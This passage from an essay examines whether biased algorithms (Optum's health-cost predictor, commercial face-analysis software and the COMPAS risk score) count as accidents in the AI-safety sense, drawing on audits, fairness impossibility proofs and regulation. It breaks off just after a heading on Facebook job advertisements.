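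The team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing this analysis. The company repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same sample, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because they changed only the label, the drop is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity.

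Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI. The company said its cost model was only one of the factors health systems should use to select patients, and the doctor's expertise was the most important.

The study tested how much doctors corrected the ranking. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Randomly picking as many patients from each score level as had joined would have produced 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%. The doctors made little difference, which counts against the view in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that systems that only make recommendations have little potential to cause harm.

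### Whether cost was the wrong thing to predict

In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, an essay that *Science* published alongside the study, Ruha Benjamin (2019) writes that Black patients "do not 'cost less,' so much as they are valued less". She traces the spending gap to segregated hospitals, racist medical teaching and unequal insurance. She also imagines the software scoring Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman whom Johns Hopkins Hospital admitted to its segregated wing in 1951. Because hospitals had spent little on Black patients, the software underestimates her need, the hospital sends her home, and she dies of cancer, much as the real Lacks did.

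Benjamin also criticises the study's explanation of the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues list transport, work and child care, discrimination by doctors, and Black patients' lower trust in medicine. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Benjamin argues that talk of patients' distrust misplaces the fault, which lies with a medical industry that has not been trustworthy.

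The history Benjamin recounts explains why cost is a misleading measure of need. This is compatible with the explanation that choosing cost as the label turned past unequal spending into unequal access to a new programme. Benjamin's essay also partly supports the accident reading, because she attributes the persistence of such inequity to carelessness. She writes that the people who design and adopt these tools "are not thinking carefully about systemic racism".

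A harder objection is that the buyers may have wanted to predict cost. Benjamin points out that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 pressed hospitals to spend less, and that results depend on whether the aim is to lower costs or to widen access to care. UnitedHealth told Government Technology that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Predicting cost was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. One of the study's researchers said in a PBS interview, *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, that you can't ask a person to do one thing and then be disappointed that they didn't do another.

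An earlier abstract of the research, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), supports both sides. It locates the root cause in "the algorithm's objective function itself", but adds that the software optimises cost appropriately from the private point of view, and treats the harm as an externality. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models the same distinction, with a private objective for the designer and a separate measure of social welfare for the policymaker. If the designer's objective was cost, nobody made a technical mistake. The firm and the public wanted different things, and the firm may have no reason to change the label the algorithm predicts.

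The study's numbers weaken this defence. Care management programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. A buyer who cared only about money should therefore have wanted to predict avoidable cost. Using that label identifies more of the avoidable spending and raises the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than half the way to the 26.7% that the health label produces. So a large part of the disparity came from a label that was a poor choice even commercially, and only the rest depends on whether the buyer valued patients' health for its own sake.

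Whether a commercially chosen proxy is an error thus depends on what the buyer was trying to do. The outcome would be an accident for a hospital that wanted to find its sickest patients and got a list of its most expensive ones, but not for an insurer that bought the same software to forecast spending.

The success of the relabelling shows that the company was willing to work on a change once researchers had found the problem, but it doesn't show what the company wanted at the start. Relabelling also leaves unequal spending in place. In the invented example, the health system still spends $800 per unit of need on group B after the programme ranks everyone correctly.

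The new label, a count of chronic conditions, includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the ways that medical data disadvantage people with poor access to care, so the count may still understate Black patients' need. The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine how that choice affects which patients a model identifies.

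### Checks on labels in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since developed ways to detect a biased label before a hospital uses it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a method on the same choice among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The method could identify the least biased label from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

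*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical software before release, requires auditors to compare a model's scores with a separate measure of clinical need. That measure can't be derived from the training label or drawn from the model's input data, and a clinician must be able to defend it. If no available measure qualifies, the audit can inform the buyer but can't pass or fail the model on equity. By these criteria, a blood test would probably be a better check on Impact Pro than a count of diagnoses, because the software already used diagnoses as inputs.

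Both proposals are useful only if someone questions the label early enough. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) gives hospital leaders a checklist to use before they buy a tool, when they can still refuse it.

US federal rules focus more on inputs than on labels. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a regulation republished on the website CustomsMobile, forbids health providers to discriminate through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. Impact Pro excluded race but used age and sex, so this duty would seem to apply to it, though for a reason unrelated to what went wrong.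 The duty would not cover a similar tool without such inputs, however badly its label measured Black patients' need.

Removing race from medical formulas wouldn't have helped in the 2019 case either, because the biased software had never used race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from a health policy research group, describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that are removing it.

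The regulations that contain the rule on decision tools were still in force in July 2026, according to the government's online copy, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). A court had struck down the gender-identity provisions, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced in June that core protections remained. The department has separate regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers federally funded programmes. Its 2026 rule removes the provisions based on effects, so the Title VI regulations prohibit only intentional discrimination, according to the HHS announcement of the rule. An unintended racial disparity caused by a cost label would fall outside them.

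### The four tests

The case passes the intention test because the developers excluded race and nothing in the study suggests that anyone wanted Black patients to lose places. But researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so the developers could have foreseen the problem. Anyone who kept using the unchanged software after October 2019 can less plausibly call the harm an accident. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth that the results were unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

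The evidence on the departure test is mixed. The study describes the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, and by that standard the software departed from what its designers wanted. But UnitedHealth said the model was designed to predict cost, which would mean it did what its designers wanted. The stated goal seems the better evidence, because hospitals used the scores to decide who needed extra care, not to plan their budgets.

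The fault test is the easiest to pass. The researchers identified one faulty component, the label, and replacing it removed most of the disparity in the manufacturer's data.

The case only partly passes the remedy test. A better label gives more of the programme's places to sicker patients, which corrects most of the wrong the software did. But most patients never get a place, and a new label does not raise what health systems spend on the Black patients among them.

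## Face-analysis software that failed on darker-skinned women

Software can fail one group badly even when its developers, unlike those in the health-care case, trained it to predict the right thing. In 2017, three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men, but two of them misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Distributional shift, the safety term Amodei had used to explain Google's "gorilla" label, explains only part of this failure.

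### The audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first looked at two existing benchmarks, sets of photographs that developers use to measure accuracy. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% of Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

The researchers then built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because their parliaments have many women. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the three darkest types counted as "darker". Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category can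 look very different. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new benchmark. The table gives the percentage of each group that each program misclassified.

| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

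The problem would have been easy to miss on the older benchmarks. If each group's error rate had stayed the same but the mix of people had matched IJB-A's, the overall error rate would have been about 2% for Microsoft, 3% for Face++ and 5% for IBM.

Bad photographs could have caused the errors, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included many people of each skin type. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits and nobody else.

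Only IBM's program gave confidence scores. Most of its scores for darker-skinned women were between 0.75 and 1, although it misclassified about a third of these women. Amodei and colleagues had warned about this kind of overconfidence.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three companies' software again and found that overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Microsoft's error had started at 6.3%, so almost none was left. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse, misclassifying 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Public criticism seems to have pushed the named companies to fix their products but did not have the same effect on their competitors.

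### Newer figures on face recognition

Police forces and border agencies use the technology to recognise who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition programs that companies choose to submit. A program gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

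The best programs are now very accurate on good photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the leading program in March 2026 missed about one true match in 500 when comparing mugshots, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

False positive rates still differ widely between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. In the March 2025 results, the top program falsely matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, and about one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that, across the ten best programs, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans,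 and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

The most extreme ratios deserve some caution because NIST has fewer photographs of narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, and because a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one leading company told the report's writers that the company sees only about a 1.5-fold racial difference in practice. But nobody seriously disputes that there is a difference. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk for NIST, Grother (2026) reported that false match rates still vary by group for most of the programs companies submit.

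Some programs have much smaller disparities between groups than others, so large disparities are not inevitable. According to NIST's December 2025 slides, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, one program produced false positives for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. With another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

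NIST gives two causes for the uneven false positives. Developers do not train the programs on diverse data, and they do not train them to equalise false positive rates between groups. A program trained on few faces from a group does not learn what distinguishes one member from another, so it mistakes one for another. Grother notes that some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits the first cause.

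### Shift and averaging

Suppose a program misclassifies 1% of people in group A and 30% of people in group B, and group A makes up 90% of the training data. Its average error is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 3.9\%$$

The company then sells the program somewhere the two groups are equally large, and the average becomes

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 15.5\%$$

This is distributional shift, and it would surprise anyone who had looked only at the average. But the program's error rate for group B is no higher than the 30% it had in the laboratory, so the change in the mix explains the company's surprise better than it explains the harm.

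The 30% might come from the training objective. Suppose the developers could have had a second program that misclassifies 4% of group A and 8% of group B. Its average error on the training data is 4.4%. Ordinary training minimises the average, so it selects the first program, at 3.9%, and would do so whenever group B made up less than 12% of the data. Even if every future customer came from the same population as the training data, group B would still get the program that misclassifies 30% of its members. In this case the fault is in the objective, which lets small gains for a large group outweigh large losses for a small one.

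Shift can also happen within a group. A program trained on the faces of Black Americans may do worse on people from Senegal, even if the proportion of darker-skinned people stays the same. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked some facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were common among the darker-skinned people they tested. The companies did not disclose their data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure came from shift and how much from averaging.

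### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can change the objective so that the worst-off group counts most. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average error of model $\theta$ on group $g$, and $p_g$ is that group's share of the data, ordinary training looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$$

while the robust method looks for

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

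During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weight of groups with high error, adjusts the model to reduce the weighted error, and repeats. In the example, it would choose the second program, because 8% is better than 30%. The choice also protects against changes in the mix of groups, since the second program's average error can't exceed 8% for any mix of A and B.

The method increases the total number of errors. Among 1,000 people in the original population, the first program makes 39 errors, 9 in group A and 30 in group B. The second makes 44, with 36 in group A and 8 in group B. Many people would accept five more errors overall, and 27 more in group A, to spare 22 people in a group of 100, but the trade could be much worse. If group B's photographs were too blurred to classify, training would keep reducing accuracy for group A with very little gain for group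 B.

Developers also have to know which group each face in the training set belongs to, and the set may contain millions of faces. They have to choose the right groups as well. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, so a developer who checked only those two groups would not have seen the 20.8% error rate for darker-skinned women.

In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues described a further difficulty with large neural networks. They can memorise every training example, so no group looks worse off during training even if one does badly on new data. The method helped much more once the researchers limited this memorising.

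Collecting more balanced data is sometimes enough. Microsoft quickly improved its results for darker-skinned women that way, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but in other experiments programs trained on balanced data were still less accurate for some groups. An organisation that buys a finished program can't retrain it, but it can set the match threshold to suit the group with the most false positives, as NIST recommends. The program will then miss more true matches in every group.

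### Whether accuracy is the problem

Some critics do not want face recognition to work equally well on everyone. In a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people have no reason to help build a tool that makes it easier for the state to watch them. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2018 that trying to "solve" bias distracts from the question of whether a system should exist at all. If the surveillance itself is wrong, a program that recognises its targets more reliably makes matters worse. The Chinese government, for example, has used face recognition widely to watch Uyghurs.

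The reply is that false matches are harming people now. About a tenth of US police departments use face recognition, and they are unlikely to stop because it works badly on some people. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted both the accuracy and the use of these systems monitored. The two positions are compatible, since some cities can ban police use, as San Francisco and Boston have, while others demand fewer false matches. But the reply only supports reducing errors and doesn't address the objection to accurate surveillance.

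Equal accuracy would not guarantee equal numbers of false matches. When police search a database for someone who isn't in it, the chance of a false match is roughly the number of photographs multiplied by the false match rate for each comparison. NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which false matches occur only between people of the same sex. The false match rate is one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. A search for a woman then has about a 20% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man. If police run 1,000 searches for each sex, they get about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men.

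If the developers equalise the two rates, the men's chance of a false match becomes four times the women's, because the database has four times as many men. Similarly, if police hold more photographs of one racial group because they have arrested its members more often, an innocent member of that group runs a greater risk of a false match, even if the program has the same error rate for every group.

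### How a false match became an arrest

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault on a security guard that he did not commit. Police had searched for the attacker by running a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face through facial recognition software, which returned Gatlin as a possible match. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officers then steered the guard into identifying him, which they later admitted was improper. They arrested him without corroborating evidence, and it took him two years to clear his name.

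The software made an error, but the police had given it a picture from which nobody should have expected a reliable identification. Grother shows that comparing very low-resolution images can itself produce false matches. This is distributional shift, because programs that work on clear portraits may fail on blurred ones, and here the police caused the shift.

The way police set up their searches can make false matches certain. NIST explains that police systems traditionally return a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the wanted person is not in the database, every face on the list is a false positive, and only an investigation can clear those people. In Gatlin's case, the investigation added to the error. Even a careful human check is not always enough, because people struggle with the same difficult images and are worse at recognising faces of races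 other than their own.

His case can't prove that a racial difference in the software's accuracy caused the match, because a picture that poor might have produced a false match for anyone.

### The four tests

The failures found in the 2017 audit meet the intention test for an accident, since nothing suggests that Microsoft, IBM or Face++ wanted to misclassify darker-skinned women. But they were partly foreseeable, because NIST had reported in 2015 that such programs did worse on women's faces. Any company that did not try to fix the problem after the audit had less excuse.

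The departure test is harder to apply because the companies published little about what they intended. None reported its accuracy on a standard benchmark, and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. But they sold the programs for general use, and the designers of a general product probably did not intend it to fail on a third of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's quick correction also suggests that the failures were unintended, though it came only after the bad publicity.

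The fault test is easier, although outsiders cannot identify the exact fault. Unrepresentative data and an objective that allows failure on a minority both count as poor design in the 2016 sense, and a 2021 policy brief calls such failures accidents. The police bear much of the fault for Gatlin's arrest.

The result of the remedy test depends on what people use the software for. If a phone fails to recognise its owner because of her skin colour, better accuracy removes the wrong. In police work, better accuracy would prevent some false matches, but officers could still arrest people on weak evidence, and governments could more effectively watch the people they already target.

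## The COMPAS risk score and conflicting definitions of fairness

Once researchers had exposed the failures in health care and face analysis, most people could agree that the software should have found the sickest patients or classified every face correctly. People did not agree on what COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, should have done. Its critics and its maker used different but reasonable standards of fairness, and the score met only its maker's. Researchers soon proved that no realistic score could have met both. If people disagree about what a system should have done, it is unclear whether its failure to do one of those things can be an accident.

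### ProPublica's analysis and the maker's reply

Northpointe, a private company, made COMPAS. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into a risk score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

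ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, the score was meant to predict reoffending in that period. They treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Their error tables covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

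| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, and ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

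Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had made an important mistake in assembling its two-year data, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. The mistake inflates the share of people who reoffended, but it has little effect on the 45% and 23% figures, which describe only people who did not reoffend.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how often people with that score reoffend. COMPAS did well by this standard, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova confirmed that a given score corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both races.

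Both standards are easy to defend. A defendant who did not reoffend can fairly complain if his race made him more likely to be flagged as high risk than others who did not reoffend. A judge would also have a fair complaint if Black and white defendants with the same score of 7 reoffended at different rates.

### Why no score could satisfy both

Chouldechova used a simple counting argument to show that the two standards conflict whenever the groups have different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, which here is reoffending.

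Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, so that $pN$ of them reoffend. Let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of reoffenders the score misses. The score then correctly flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ people. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every correctly flagged person there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrongly flagged ones, so the number of false positives is

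$$\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\,(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$$

The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates $p$, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people. In group A the base rate is 0.5. The score flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Since 60% of the people flagged must be reoffenders, it also flags 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 40%. In group B the base rate is 0.3. The score flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of about 17%.

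A developer can close this gap only by creating another. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean missing 74% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's. Chouldechova calculates that the same adjustment in the Broward data would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Alternatively, the developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 40%. Both error rates would then be equal across the groups, but only 39% of flagged people in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A, and a judge who knew this would have good reason to treat the same label differently by group.

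The identity also implies that the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points in Broward's false positive gap. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off between low and high risk. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The average score for non-reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and the average score for reoffenders must also be the same in both groups.

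Call the average score of non-reoffenders $x$ and that of reoffenders $y$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x, \quad\text{which gives}\quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same for both groups, this equation can hold in both only if the groups have equal base rates (the same $p$) or prediction is perfect ($x=0$ and $y=1$). Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction.

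The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the same conflict. Kleinberg and his co-authors did not recommend which condition to give up.

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that the disparity it had found "arises inevitably from the test's design". That is right if the design includes Northpointe's standard. But since it was mathematically impossible to meet every standard of fairness at once, people still had to choose which to give up. The company or the county could have given up Northpointe's standard and set different cut-offs for each race, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases.

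### An accident needs an intended result

The 2016 definition of an accident compares what a system did with what its designer wanted. Every kind of accident that Amodei and colleagues describe involves a correct objective that the system fails to achieve.

Suppose Broward County had wanted a score that was "accurate and fair to both races", an informal objective of the kind the definition allows. COMPAS met this objective if fairness means that scores have the same meaning for both races, but failed it if fairness means equal error rates. No design, however careful, could have satisfied both readings, so the failure isn't evidence of carelessness.

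A defender of the definition could answer that only the designer's intention counts. If Northpointe wanted scores to mean the same for both races, it got what it wanted, and ProPublica's complaint is about the company's goal. This keeps the definition clear, but it lets the company that builds a system decide which of its harms are accidents. It also assumes that Northpointe chose its standard in advance. There is some evidence that the company had considered race, since an earlier study it conducted measured how often the score correctly ranked pairs of defendants by risk and found 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. However, a score can be about equally accurate for both groups by this measure and still have very unequal false positive rates.

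Whether the gap counts as an accident also depends on when the score was used. The broader 2016 definition treats harmful and unexpected results as accidents, and before 2016 Northpointe might have been surprised by ProPublica's figures. Once the proofs were public, anyone who used a score like COMPAS on groups with different base rates could estimate the gap in advance, so it may still be unintended but is no longer unexpected.

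### Specifications as political choices

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* that safety researchers often confuse normative uncertainty with normative indeterminacy. Under normative uncertainty, a right standard exists and the system has yet to learn it, for example by observing what people prefer, whereas indeterminacy means there is no agreed standard to learn. More data can reduce uncertainty, but indeterminacy lasts until people settle on a standard.

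Dobbe and colleagues compare the problem of defining fairness to the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Some philosophers think there is an exact number that nobody knows, while others think the answer depends on how a community uses the word. Dobbe and colleagues associate the mathematical definitions of fairness with the second view. Each definition draws a usable line, but people outside machine learning may mean something else by fairness, and the definition leaves that disagreement for someone to deal with later.

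Their title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In her account, a choice is hard when the options are similarly important but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang was writing about one person choosing, for example, between two careers. Dobbe and his co-authors apply the idea to groups, whose members have different interests and different amounts of power. They conclude that the choice is political, because whoever has the power to write the specification decides for everyone else.

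Equal error rates mainly protect defendants who would not have reoffended, while scores with a consistent meaning mainly help the officials who rely on them. The proofs that these two definitions of fairness conflict do not establish which should take priority. COMPAS, a commercial product, nevertheless had a choice between them built in, and public argument about that choice began only after reporters obtained the records.

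Dobbe and colleagues want developers to involve the people affected while still defining the problem, and to give dissenters a way to challenge the design. For a pretrial score, those people would include defendants, victims and public defenders as well as judges. If these groups can't agree, the developers should keep open the option of not building the system.

This is more useful for describing the problem than for solving it. People may still disagree after long discussion, and then someone must decide. Declining to build the score doesn't avoid the choice either, because judges would still estimate risk, and the theorem applies to their estimates too. Their estimates may also be worse, since Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement.

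### Whether error rates measure discrimination

Some statisticians think that the conflict matters less than it seems, because unequal error rates were never good evidence of discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from the decision a court has to make. If detaining someone costs $c$ and preventing a crime is worth $b$, the court should detain a defendant whose risk $r$ satisfies

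$$r \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set the threshold at 25%. Applying that threshold to everyone treats equally risky people alike, which Corbett-Davies and Goel regard as close to the ordinary legal and economic idea of fairness. A court would discriminate if it used different thresholds by race, for example by releasing white defendants with a 30% risk and detaining Black defendants with the same risk. The false positive rate, however, is calculated over everyone who does not reoffend, including people far from the threshold, so it depends heavily on how risk is distributed within each group.

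Their examples are persuasive. Suppose police start arresting many more people in group A for minor drug offences, which adds 300 defendants. The score rates them all as low risk, and none reoffends. Group A's false positives stay at 200, but its non-reoffenders rise from 500 to 800, so its false positive rate falls from 40% to 25%. By that measure the score has become fairer to group A, though the only change is that police have arrested more of its members.

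A developer can also lower a false positive rate by making predictions worse. Using the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending that ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants. They then made the scores of Black defendants less precise by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates of the two groups became equal when the model ranked Black defendants correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of the Black defendants still detained under this model would have been detained by chance.

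The better way to equalise the rates is to set a different threshold for each group. If 25% is the right threshold for everyone, equal false positive rates would require about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The 2018 paper prints these figures in reverse, but it later describes the white threshold as too strict, which only fits this order.) Courts would then detain some white defendants they should release, and release some riskier Black defendants. The victims of those released would often also be Black, because most violent crime happens between people who know each other.

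Corbett-Davies and Goel also criticize Northpointe's standard, calibration, as weak evidence that a score is fair. For example, a bank could predict default from an applicant's postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy Black applicants because they live in poorer areas.

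They make a good case that an error-rate gap can't by itself prove discrimination, but the gap can still be a harm. If a court jailed everyone COMPAS flagged and nobody else, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would go to jail at nearly twice the rate of their white counterparts. If the court used the same flags to offer drug treatment or help with housing, the gap would instead mean that those Black defendants were offered help more often. Chouldechova stresses that a score's effect depends on how people use it, and that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

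Using a single threshold also involves a value judgement, that detention does the same harm whoever is detained. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that greater harm to Black defendants or to single parents could justify different thresholds. In a revised version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) contrast screening for diabetes, where most people want roughly the same thing, with college admissions, where people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. They urge designers to recognise algorithms "as encoding policy choices".

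That brings them close to Dobbe and his co-authors, but Corbett-Davies and Goel want statisticians to estimate risk as accurately as possible and leave policymakers to decide what to do about it. Dobbe and his co-authors doubt that anyone can separate the two jobs so neatly. COMPAS gives them some support, because Northpointe both estimated risk and decided which scores to call "high".

### Rearrest and reoffending

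Everyone in this dispute measured reoffending by new arrests, which are a proxy for crime, much as spending was a proxy for illness. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as non-reoffenders may have reoffended. American police are also more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same drug offences. Part of the difference between Black and white defendants' recorded reoffending rates, 51% and 39%, may therefore reflect policing. If so, a score calibrated to arrests would overstate Black defendants' risk of committing crimes.

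Arrests for violent offences seem to be a more reliable measure of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for these offences matched what victims reported. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. A better label might narrow the gap in base rates, but it probably wouldn't remove the conflict between definitions of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute the remaining difference to past social and economic discrimination, which changing the score can't undo.

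### The four tests

COMPAS meets the intention test for an accident, since nothing in ProPublica's 2016 analysis suggests that Northpointe wanted to wrongly flag Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The case is weaker for an agency that adopted such a score after 2016, because it could have predicted the disparity.

The departure test gives no single answer on race, because the score did what Northpointe later said it should do but not what ProPublica thought it should. By Northpointe's own standard, however, the score was unfair to women, because women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. The company sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

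On the fault test, the score's treatment of women is again the clearest failure, and the county is at least partly to blame. Using arrests as the label is plausibly a fault too. But most of the racial gap in false positives can't be traced to a faulty part, because it would appear in any imperfect score that had the same PPV and FNR for two groups with these base rates.

For the same reason, the racial gap fails the remedy test. Equalising the false positive rates would resolve ProPublica's complaint but give someone else a legitimate complaint. By contrast, using the women's version of COMPAS would fix the scores for women, and a better label would make the estimates more accurate.

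## Job advertisements shown more to men than to women

A small careers website advertised on Facebook and wanted both men and women to see its ad. The aim was clearer than in the dispute over COMPAS, where people disagreed about what a fair score would be. Facebook showed the ad to more men than women, probably because other companies were paying more to reach women. Of the accidents described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", this most resembles a side effect, such as a robot knocking over a vase while crossing a room.

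### A notice about science careers

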